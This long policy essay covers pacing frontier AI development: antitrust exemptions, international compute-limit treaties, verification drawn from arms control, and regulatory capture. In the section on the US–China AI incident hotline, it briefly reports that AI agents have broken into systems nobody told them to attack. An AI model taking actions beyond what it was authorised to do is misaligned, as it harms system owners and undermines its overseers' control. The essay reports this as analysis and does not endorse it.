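Critics doubt that safety is the motive. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's proposals would create an AI cartel that benefits Anthropic, because only rich, established companies can meet heavy requirements. Clubic reports that David Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being a duopoly and called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel. Freedom Bunker relays a different objection from Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, who says Amodei worries about aligning AI but does nothing to align the officials who would hold the off switch.

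The critics have some historical support. In 1933 the National Industrial Recovery Act suspended antitrust law for industries that wrote "codes of fair competition" with the government's approval. Industries wrote more than 500 codes, and many restricted output or kept prices up. Government supervision did not prevent these restrictions, partly because officials depended on the industries for information. The Supreme Court struck the system down in 1935. An enforceable antitrust exemption would also prevent the cheating that normally breaks up a cartel.

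But the details of the speed limit don't fit the accusation well. Anthropic's own 14-day rule applies only to new models that advance the frontier. A similar law would slow the leaders but let a start-up catch up at full speed, and would slow the start-up only if it tried to overtake them. A cartel would instead hold back the start-ups. The accusation is stronger against the rule's fixed costs, such as hosting evaluators and paying for audits, which would burden a start-up much more than Google.

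Prices could also help the Justice Department distinguish a slowdown from a cartel, which makes money by producing less and charging more. Under IFP's version of pacing, companies would move some chips from automated research to serving customers, so the supply of existing models should rise and their prices should fall. If prices rose after a slowdown began, or if the companies discussed prices or customers in the forum, the department would have good reason to suspect a cartel. An exemption could require the companies to give the department their price and usage data every quarter, and could lapse after two years unless Congress voted to renew it.

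## Keeping restraint mutual among states

An American law that slowed AI development would not bind Chinese companies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. A government that shares even part of that fear needs other governments to hold back too, and no court can force them to keep a promise to do so. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and it has no police to enforce its rulings.

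A state that catches another breaking a treaty can suspend its own obligations, withdraw, or retaliate elsewhere, for example with tariffs. Withdrawal is usually easy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea, which announced its departure in January 2003, tested a bomb less than four years later. Suspension has the same drawbacks as it had for Alder and Birch. Racing in reply adds to the danger, and threatening to do so deters cheating only if the other side would notice the cheating in time.

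Checking is also harder between states, because each suspects the other's inspectors of spying. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's planes photograph their military sites, and Nikita Khrushchev rejected the idea as espionage. Inspections are riskier for an AI company than for a missile base, because an inspector can't carry off a missile but could copy a frontier model's weights onto a few hard drives.

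### Lessons from arms control

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear plants don't feed weapons programmes, sets deadlines for detecting the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. This is roughly what a state would need for a first bomb, and is set at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect such a loss within a month if the material is nearly ready for a weapon, three months if it is in spent fuel, and a year if it is low-enriched uranium. These deadlines roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into a bomb, so that the loss can be detected before the bomb is finished.

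Even with a precise quantity, accounting can't detect every diversion. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, so the International Atomic Energy Agency adds cameras and seals. The agency used to look mainly at the sites that states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while the agency was checking its declared material. Since 1997, states have been able to sign a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and swab them for traces of uranium.

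The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year, up to ten at bases with deployed missiles or bombers and up to eight elsewhere. This was enough to monitor hundreds of missiles because each side had already told the other the location and identifying number of each missile. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the host told them how many warheads each missile carried, and they picked one missile to check. The host could cover the warheads, so the inspectors learned little beyond how many there were. Sampling a company's training runs works the same way and also depends on having a complete list.

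New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States then withheld its own data in return. Both governments said they would stay within the warhead limit. But from March 2020 until the treaty expired in February 2026, neither had inspectors on the ground to confirm it.

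The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the treaty's Executive Council within 12 hours can stop the inspection. No state has ever made such a demand. An accuser risks finding nothing, revealing how it knew where to look, and facing a demand in return. After a nerve agent attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the treaty's inspectors to confirm what the poison was, but it did not ask them to search Russia. An AI agreement should probably rely mainly on randomly selected inspections, which involve no accusation, and keep the right to demand one as a backup.

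The 2015 Iran nuclear deal prevented Russia and China from using their Security Council vetoes to protect Iran from sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism on 28 August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. The mechanism applied only to Iran, however. When the United States abandoned the deal in 2018, it faced no automatic penalty, and Iran responded a year later by starting to exceed the deal's nuclear limits.

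The Security Council can't sanction the United States or China, since each has a veto. An automatic response between the two would have to be one that each can carry out on its own. For example, if one side exceeded a training limit, the other could gain the right to exceed it by the same amount, starting 30 days after inspectors confirmed the breach, unless both agreed otherwise.

AI lacks several things that made these treaties work. Physics fixes how much plutonium makes a bomb, but nobody knows how much computing makes a dangerous model, and the amount falls as methods improve. A finished training run leaves no residue for inspectors to swab. The same chips are used to train models and to run them for customers, and anyone who steals a model can copy it for almost nothing.

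### Checking a limit on training runs

Chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium because they are physical and expensive, few factories can make the best ones, and frontier developers need thousands of them. They are often counted in H100s, after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. The table assumes that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, which is optimistic, and uses 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling. It shows how long a hidden group of chips would need for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, and for one a hundred times smaller.

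| Hidden chips (H100s) | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 198 years | 22 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | 14 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 140 megawatts |

The table can be used to set deadlines for detection, like the IAEA's. With a limit of 10²⁶, inspectors who could find any hidden group of 10,000 chips within three months would usually be in time. With a limit of 10²⁴, they would have about a day, so they would have to find the chips before anyone switched them on. The Iran deal allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to a suspicious site. In that time, 1,000 chips could finish two runs at the lower limit, and their owner could wipe the disks.

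The first job is to count the chips. New chips are easier to count because inspectors could record serial numbers at the factories and follow each chip to a registered address. To find existing chips, Scher and colleagues propose that governments combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. They reject voluntary registration because each side would assume that the other was hiding some. They also point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of missing chips, however small their share of the total. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s and the count missed 1 percent, the missing 200,000 could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in six days.

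Next, someone has to monitor what the registered chips do. A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city, so satellites and power companies can detect it, but neither can show whether it is training a model. Traffic between the chips is better evidence, because thousands of chips constantly exchange results in a large training run, while producing a chatbot's answer usually takes only a small group. Inspectors could meter the traffic between groups or limit the capacity of the cables connecting them. Scher and colleagues eventually want tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips, which would allow fewer inspections and give owners more freedom. Until such chips exist, they want inspectors to have continuing physical access.

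Site visits would then confirm that the meters are genuine and that the chip count matches the register. New START's method would suit these visits quite well. Each side would declare its data centres, the other would pick a fixed number at random to visit each year, and the host could cover everything except serial numbers and cables.

Inspectors may need to verify the size of a declared training run without learning how it worked. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer keeps a full record of the training, and inspectors later repeat random stretches of it and check that the results match the fingerprints. If a developer had falsified a tenth of the record, checking 30 random stretches would miss this about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰).

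The repeat runs would have to happen on a computer that shows the inspectors only "match" or "no match". In the late 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA scientists worked on a similar device for nuclear material from weapons, which measured the plutonium inside a sealed container and showed only a pass or a fail. No treaty has used it. Both sides have to trust the box, because the host fears that it leaks secrets and the inspector fears that it always shows a pass. One way to address this is for the two sides to build several boxes together and each take some apart.

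Most of this equipment doesn't exist outside laboratories. IFP recommends that the American testing body CAISI and industry jointly lead a consortium to build prototypes, with shared test hardware, prizes, and one data centre designed so that outsiders can verify what it does. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign computing without the other country's cooperation, which is how the superpowers counted each other's missile silos before they allowed inspections. This work is worth funding even if no treaty follows, because a regulator checking Alder's training records would need most of the same tools.

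### Hidden sites, scattered chips and better methods

A hidden site with 1,000 chips would use about as much power as a thousand American homes and could fit in an ordinary warehouse. Intelligence agencies would probably miss some sites like this. A limit near 10²⁶ operations would still work if they did, because 1,000 chips need three years to reach it, but a limit near 10²⁴ would not.

A state could also cheat by spreading its chips across many small sites. Scher and colleagues would forbid more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. But in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind showed, on small models, that separate groups of chips can train a model together while exchanging data about 500 times less often than usual. A year later the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents. A state willing to spend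 $100 million could in principle spread about 200 legal groups of 16 chips around the country and reach 10²⁶ operations in a year, or longer if the links between them slowed the work. An agreement would therefore need to limit chips per owner as well as per site, and include a register good enough to show when 200 small buyers are really one.

Better methods are a bigger threat to the scheme than either of these. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which 16 chips could do in about a week. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold on its own. Any fixed limit therefore weakens every year, so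 the parties would have to lower it on a schedule, and eventually it would cover home computers.

A limit on training also misses some of the computing that makes models more capable. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the successes. Much of that work is running a model, so the readings from a meter on the cables may look like those from serving customers.

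### A draft agreement to halt the frontier

MIRI's draft holds that the only acceptable response is to stop development, potentially for decades, until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Other countries would join for the benefits offered or under pressure such as sanctions.

- The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations.
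- It would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and inspectors would check that these used only approved methods.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.

These limits are very low. The prohibited level is a tenth of the EU's threshold for its heavier duties and a hundredth of the American state threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so training it again would be illegal. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody can say where the danger begins, and overshooting would be much worse than stopping early. People could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

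Because better methods would undermine the limits, the draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. This is the weakest part of the plan, because research doesn't require a large facility and AI models do a growing share of it, so a state that cheated would need fewer people each year. Inspectors could in principle monitor the chips that run those models, but the draft deliberately concentrates on training because controlling how people use models would be much more invasive.

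The response to a breach would escalate. Against states outside the agreement, members would begin with export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. If a state or group was heading for superintelligence anyway, members would use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then turn to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. That wording seems broad enough to include sabotage and military strikes. Threatening a small country with these might work, as it sometimes has with nuclear programmes. Threatening the United States or China would risk war between nuclear powers, so between these two leading members the agreement depends on each one's fear of superintelligence and of being caught.

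Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, governments could abuse the monitoring, and the world would forgo useful AI. They say the political will doesn't exist, and they propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms control usually has. Those early steps are more useful than the final treaty for anyone designing an institution now, since a chip register and an inspection routine would also help enforce a much looser limit.

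### Can anyone constrain development at all?

Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development* that no international regime can constrain frontier AI development. He is a physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former US under secretary for science, and he accepts that the risks are real. His objections concern verification, self-interest and the benefits of AI.

On verification, he ranks technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them. Nuclear weapons need large plants and special materials. Biological weapons can leave some signs, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences or a campaign to vaccinate a country's own population. He writes that AI leaves no signs. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster looks like weather forecasting, and a determined person needs only "a credit card and a cloud account".

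His example doesn't support the conclusion. The usual estimate of the operations in a training run is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴

Under the table's assumptions, that is 1,000 H100s for more than ten weeks. Satellites wouldn't detect this, but the cloud company would know who had rented the chips, and a law could require it to ask why. Llama 3 is also far from today's frontier models, which need much larger and more conspicuous sites. Koonin is right about copying, because once a model is stolen or published, no inspector can get it back. His argument will also get stronger if efficiency keeps improving.

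On self-interest, Koonin argues that states keep easy promises and break demanding ones, as they have with greenhouse gas targets, and that AI brings military power as well as money. Open societies would comply visibly, while for authoritarian ones compliance would be "voluntary and unverifiable", so a treaty would restrain only the side that needed it least. This is a good reason not to sign an agreement without inspections, but his argument against any treaty depends on his first objection, that inspections can't work. States have also accepted strict limits when they feared the alternative. The superpowers each had more than 10,000 strategic warheads in 1990, and New START limited them to 1,550 each, though the earlier figure was counted under a different treaty with somewhat different rules. Koonin grants that nonproliferation slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and the pacing proposals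 are likewise meant only to slow AI development.

His last objection may be the hardest to answer. Few voters miss a nuclear weapons programme, but doctors, farmers and programmers would all lose something if AI stopped improving, and he doubts that any government could resist their pressure for long. MIRI's decades-long halt seems very vulnerable to this objection. A delay of a few months on the largest runs is much less vulnerable, particularly if companies spend the time serving more customers with the models they have.

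Koonin would accept narrow agreements where the harmful use is distinct and the benefits are small: autonomous weapons with no meaningful human control, AI for designing biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on nuclear command systems. His model is DNA-order screening, where inspectors have a real chokepoint. He notes that the historian Niall Ferguson, in another Hoover paper, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion and calls for a rapid US–China détente built on AI arms control.

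The evidence supports a position between Koonin's and MIRI's. For the next few years, two governments that both wanted to limit the very largest training runs could probably check compliance well enough to rely on it. They could not check a limit low enough to stop progress, and even the high limit will stop being checkable as methods improve and more countries make their own chips.

### Where the governments stand

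No government has agreed to limit training, but the United States and China have started to talk about accidents. Trump and Xi ended a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026 by agreeing to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described a meeting just before the summit as the countries' first AI dialogue, though their officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

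A hotline can help keep a mistake from starting a spiral of retaliation, though it doesn't verify or limit what either state does. AI agents have already broken into systems that nobody told them to attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. The article also reports that it was unclear what counts as an "incident" and who would answer at each end. If the two governments settled those questions, they would have the beginnings of a reporting duty. A state that found a suspicious data centre could also use the hotline to ask about it before making a public accusation.

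The November meeting in Shenzhen added a little. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. That goes beyond a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or be monitored. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was still a change from September,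 when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

China reacted with hostility to the companies' pacing proposals. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reported that Beijing dismissed Amodei's September essay as a "Cold War playbook". The state-run Global Times described the essay as an attempt to curb China's progress through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

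The objection has some substance. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Beijing would be agreeing to slow down while staying short of chips, which would make its present disadvantage permanent. Amodei argues that the United States can slow down only if it is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead, and IFP likewise recommends tighter chip controls and joint work with China on guidelines and verification. Both positions make sense, but together they leave very little to trade. A serious offer would probably have to exchange some access to chips for inspections of where the chips go, which would also help with the counting. Trump seems to be moving the other way, since he said after Shenzhen that he wanted to sell China only older chips.

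The chip dispute is also the one area where the two states already practise reciprocity. Washington tightened its restrictions days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, so Beijing could respond by letting the suspension lapse. Export controls also make verification harder, because they push China to make more of its own chips, which American sales records don't cover.

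Britain is trying a wider forum, the G20 group of large economies. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he wants the G20 to agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Third, independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. Fourth, AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

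The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He has offered other countries the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute, which could be more useful than a G20 declaration if the institute trained inspectors for countries that have none. China might not accept British inspectors because Britain shares so much intelligence with the United States. A checking body would therefore also need staff from countries that Beijing trusts.

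The four guardrails currently specify no model, threshold or deadline, so a government could sign the compact without changing anything. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and those could supply the numbers.

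## Protecting the regulator from the companies it oversees

Whether a limit on AI comes from a treaty, a statute or a company's own promise, some official will eventually have to decide if a company has broken it. If holding back a model for three months costs Alder $200 million, Alder can sensibly spend several million on influencing the official who might order the delay. It can do this legally by hiring her deputy, supplying the only data she has, or donating to the legislators who set her budget. Changing who pays the evaluators, as the Gujarat experiment did, protects the people who gather the evidence but not the agency that has to act on it.

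### Why agencies drift towards industry

In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost entirely in name, and that it would take the railroads' view more and more as it aged. The letter helped to inspire Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which describes a life cycle for regulatory agencies. Passing the statute can take reformers twenty years and usually requires a scandal. The young agency is keen but inexperienced, and the companies have better lawyers. Then the public loses interest, legislators stop defending the agency, and its staff learn to avoid fights. In the last stage, the agency mostly protects the industry's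 status quo. Anyone founding an AI agency now should plan for the years after public attention fades.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...". He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An industry can ask the state for cash, barriers against new rivals, help against substitute products, or price-fixing. Cash is often the least useful to the industry, because it attracts new firms that take a share. Stigler therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. By 1971, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation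 in 1938.

Stigler also found that rules for trucks reflected railroads' interests. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, and so didn't compete with trains, but only 7,000 if it served two or more. Across the states, weight limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where railroads hauled freight over long distances, for which trucks were little competition.

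Industries win contests over regulation because their gains are concentrated. Suppose a rule gives ten companies $100 million each and costs 200 million people $10 each. The public loses twice what the companies gain, but each company will hire lobbyists to support the rule, while hardly anyone will take the time to oppose it over $10.

Stigler's own evidence shows that regulation doesn't always favour the largest firms. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed and the largest got 3.8 percent, because small firms have political influence too. AI start-ups also have supporters among legislators, so it is not obvious that a frontier AI law would favour the largest developers.

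Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague, made the theory less absolute in a 1976 paper. He modelled officials who want votes from consumers as well as support from industry, so they usually give neither side everything it wants. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he has also distinguished a regulation's benefits from its effects on competition. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) demand for proof that new drugs work may be good for patients, but big companies can afford it far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the cost of complying led many smaller banks to leave the business.

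### When an official keeps quiet

Stigler treated the regulator as something an industry buys. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, models how the purchase works. Congress can't observe a company's true costs, so it hires an agency to find out. The agency sometimes gets proof that would cost the company money if Congress saw it. The agency can't forge proof, but it can hide it, and the company will pay it to do so. These payments are worth less to the agency than they cost the company, because they have to be indirect, such as a job years later.

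Adding the risk of getting caught gives a simple condition. An official reports what she has found only if

*r* + *q* × *L* > *k* × *G*

where *r* is her reward for reporting, *q* is the chance that someone exposes her silence, *L* is what she would then lose, *G* is what the silence is worth to the company, and *k* is the share of *G* that the company can turn into something she values.

Suppose an inspector learns that a filter made by Alder, an AI company, fails. Her silence is worth $200 million to Alder, which can pass on 1 percent of that, or $2 million, by giving her a well-paid job. If she has a one in ten chance of exposure and would lose $1 million in salary and pension, her expected loss is only $100,000. The agency would therefore have to pay her more than $1.9 million for an honest report. No government will do that, and a large reward would also tempt her to exaggerate. Whether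 a filter is good enough is partly a judgement, which is easier to fake than the proof assumed in the model.

Changing the other terms is cheaper than paying a reward. Suppose a second official also sees the test log, which raises *q* to one half. Higher pay raises *L* to $3 million, and a temporary ban on working for Alder halves *k*. Her expected loss from silence is now $1.5 million and the favour is worth $1 million, so she is better off being honest even without a reward. Laffont and Tirole emphasise reducing the stakes, *G*. An order that returns customers to Alder's previous model costs Alder less than a total ban, so Alder has less reason to corrupt the person who signs it.

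In the model, an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping Congress ignorant about the industry. Frontier developers know far more about their AI models than any legislature does, so a developer that wants to keep legislators ignorant starts with an advantage.

### Influence without favours

A company can influence an official without offering her anything if she sees only what it shows her. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses "information capture" for a more aggressive version, in which companies overwhelm an agency with so much technical material that only they can follow the argument. She and two colleagues studied 90 air pollution rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency and found that, before publishing its proposals, the agency had more than a hundred times as many recorded contacts with industry as with public-interest groups. By the time the public could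 comment, the agency had largely settled the content of the rules.

Officials can also come to share the industry's views. James Kwak, writing about the 2008 financial crisis, argued that regulators adopt the views of people they see as like themselves, people with higher status, and people they know socially. This seems a real danger in AI, because some government testers came from the labs and probably still have friends there. Such an official can approve Alder's filter in good faith because she trusts the judgment of the engineers who built it, who are the smartest people she knows.

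Cutting officials off from industry would be a mistake because they would know even less. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* presents a model in which complete immunity from industry influence is not always best for the public.

### Proving it

People allege capture far more often than they prove it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) compare the usual evidence to a loud argument between a father and son a few days before the father is murdered, which makes the son a reasonable suspect but isn't enough to convict him. Similarly, Olney's letter proves only that one interested lawyer predicted what the Commission would do. Carpenter and Moss also criticise the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to cotton dust rules once they had complied, and concluded that the firms liked the barrier the rules created for newcomers.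 Inertia, or broad public support for the rules, would explain the silence just as well.

They want anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- what the public interest required, in enough detail that someone else could dispute it;
- that the policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted;
- that the industry meant this to happen, and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

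In the conclusion to the book, Moss and Carpenter write that most regulation, perhaps all of it, is weakly captured, meaning that it serves the public less well than it could but still does more good than harm. Strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, is probably much rarer. The distinction matters because people who find some influence often call for abolishing the agency. ProMarket likewise argues that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a regulatory system.

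Carpenter calls it "corrosive capture" when industry weakens the rules. The airlines in Stigler's account instead wanted strict rules that kept competitors out. An AI company might want strict rules if it worries more about new rivals, or weak ones if it worries more about its own compliance costs.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Amodei's model for an AI regulator, has never had enough engineers to inspect everything, so it authorizes manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking. On the Boeing 737 MAX, it at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and eventually 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

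In both 737 MAX crashes, software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and the FAA officials who agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual didn't know that. Boeing had a strong reason to keep the differences from older 737s small, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots.

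A House of Representatives committee investigation, published in September 2020, found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, for example over how well to protect the rudder cables from engine debris. The committee also published a 2016 survey by Boeing of its employees who did checks for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

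The Boeing 737 MAX case meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture better than most. The public interest was clear, FAA managers shifted decisions in Boeing's favour, and Boeing had worked to bring that about. But part of the failure was deception. In a 2021 settlement of more than $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them. An honest and independent FAA could have made the same mistake about the manual if it relied on Boeing for the facts. The capture was also weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the public was still better off with the FAA than without it. In the nine years before the first crash, only one passenger died in an accident on a scheduled US airline flight.

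### The drilling regulator that collected the money

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the royalties, and enforced safety rules on their rigs. The royalties and fees came to billions of dollars a year, making them one of the government's largest sources of income after taxes. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

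The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion concluded that the pursuit of revenue had repeatedly taken priority over safety at the Minerals Management Service. In 1991 the Service proposed requiring companies to adopt systematic safety management plans, but the industry preferred a voluntary standard, and the Service didn't require the plans until after the explosion. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. According to the Interior Department's inspector general, inspectors in one Louisiana office had accepted hunting trips and tickets to sports events, and one had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there.

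In Carpenter and Moss's book, Christopher Carrigan disputes that industry capture explains the Minerals Management Service's failures before the Deepwater Horizon spill. Presidents and legislators of both parties wanted more drilling, as did most voters when petrol was expensive, and the Service complied. The worst scandal before the spill, in which staff partied with oil company employees, happened in a Denver office that sold oil and didn't inspect rigs. On this view, an agency can neglect safety because elected officials want it to, and better ethics rules wouldn't help.

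Each explanation can be true of some decisions. The inspector with a job offer fits the condition above almost exactly, while politics probably contributed a lot to the 19-year delay. A future AI agency would face both kinds of pressure. Governments want AI for growth and military power, so an official who approves a model without proper scrutiny may be obeying a minister rather than Alder.

### Industry influence on AI policy

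In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues made an early attempt to map the channels through which AI companies influence policy. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts and counted how many raised each channel.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What Alder might do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Persuade officials to focus on the dangers Alder already tests for |
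| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, and offer legislators draft text |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund the researchers whom the agency consults |
| Information management | 9 | Choose which test results the agency sees |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Send famous scientists to meetings |
| Media capture | 7 | Give friendly journalists better access |

The 17 policy experts mostly feared that industry would get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed the wrong goals. The counts reflect their worries before any of the state laws existed, so they don't measure how often companies used a channel or whether it worked.

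American agencies generally have to publish proposed rules and consider comments from anyone who writes in. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the responses to 40 AI-related requests for comment from ten federal agencies. They dropped very short submissions and mass mailings, then used language models to extract every source cited in the remaining 2,664 comments.

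At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses, which suggests that companies were not overwhelming agencies with evidence. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which speak for companies, cited laws more than three times as often as the companies themselves, so firms may leave the formal argument to them. All groups commonly cited their own work, and 38 commenters accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations.

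Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. That seems right about comments, but the study provides little evidence about influence because it didn't examine whether any agency changed its position. A developer's statement about its own unreleased model may also carry more weight than fifty citations, because nobody else can check it. Tran and colleagues also note that companies have other routes, including lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress.

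AI companies spend much more on lobbying and political campaigns than they used to. OpenAI's federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and both OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $26 million. Campaign money is larger. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposes strict state AI laws, had raised about $125 million by the end of 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own political action committees. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

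Whether this buys votes is uncertain. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* (October 2025) noted that people expected the AI committees to repeat the success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's fund, but that the evidence that Fairshake had swung elections was weak. A fund can still work by frightening legislators who would have won anyway. The split among the companies gives some protection, because Anthropic and Leading the Future have strong reasons to expose each other's lobbying, but not on questions where all the large developers agree.

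The best candidate cases of capture so far are the tenfold cuts to the maximum fines in California's and New York's laws. The cuts favored the industry, and industry groups had lobbied against the stronger bills, but there is no proof that the lobbying caused the cuts. Legislators may instead have wanted the three states' laws to match, or a bill that the governor would sign.

### Remedies and their costs

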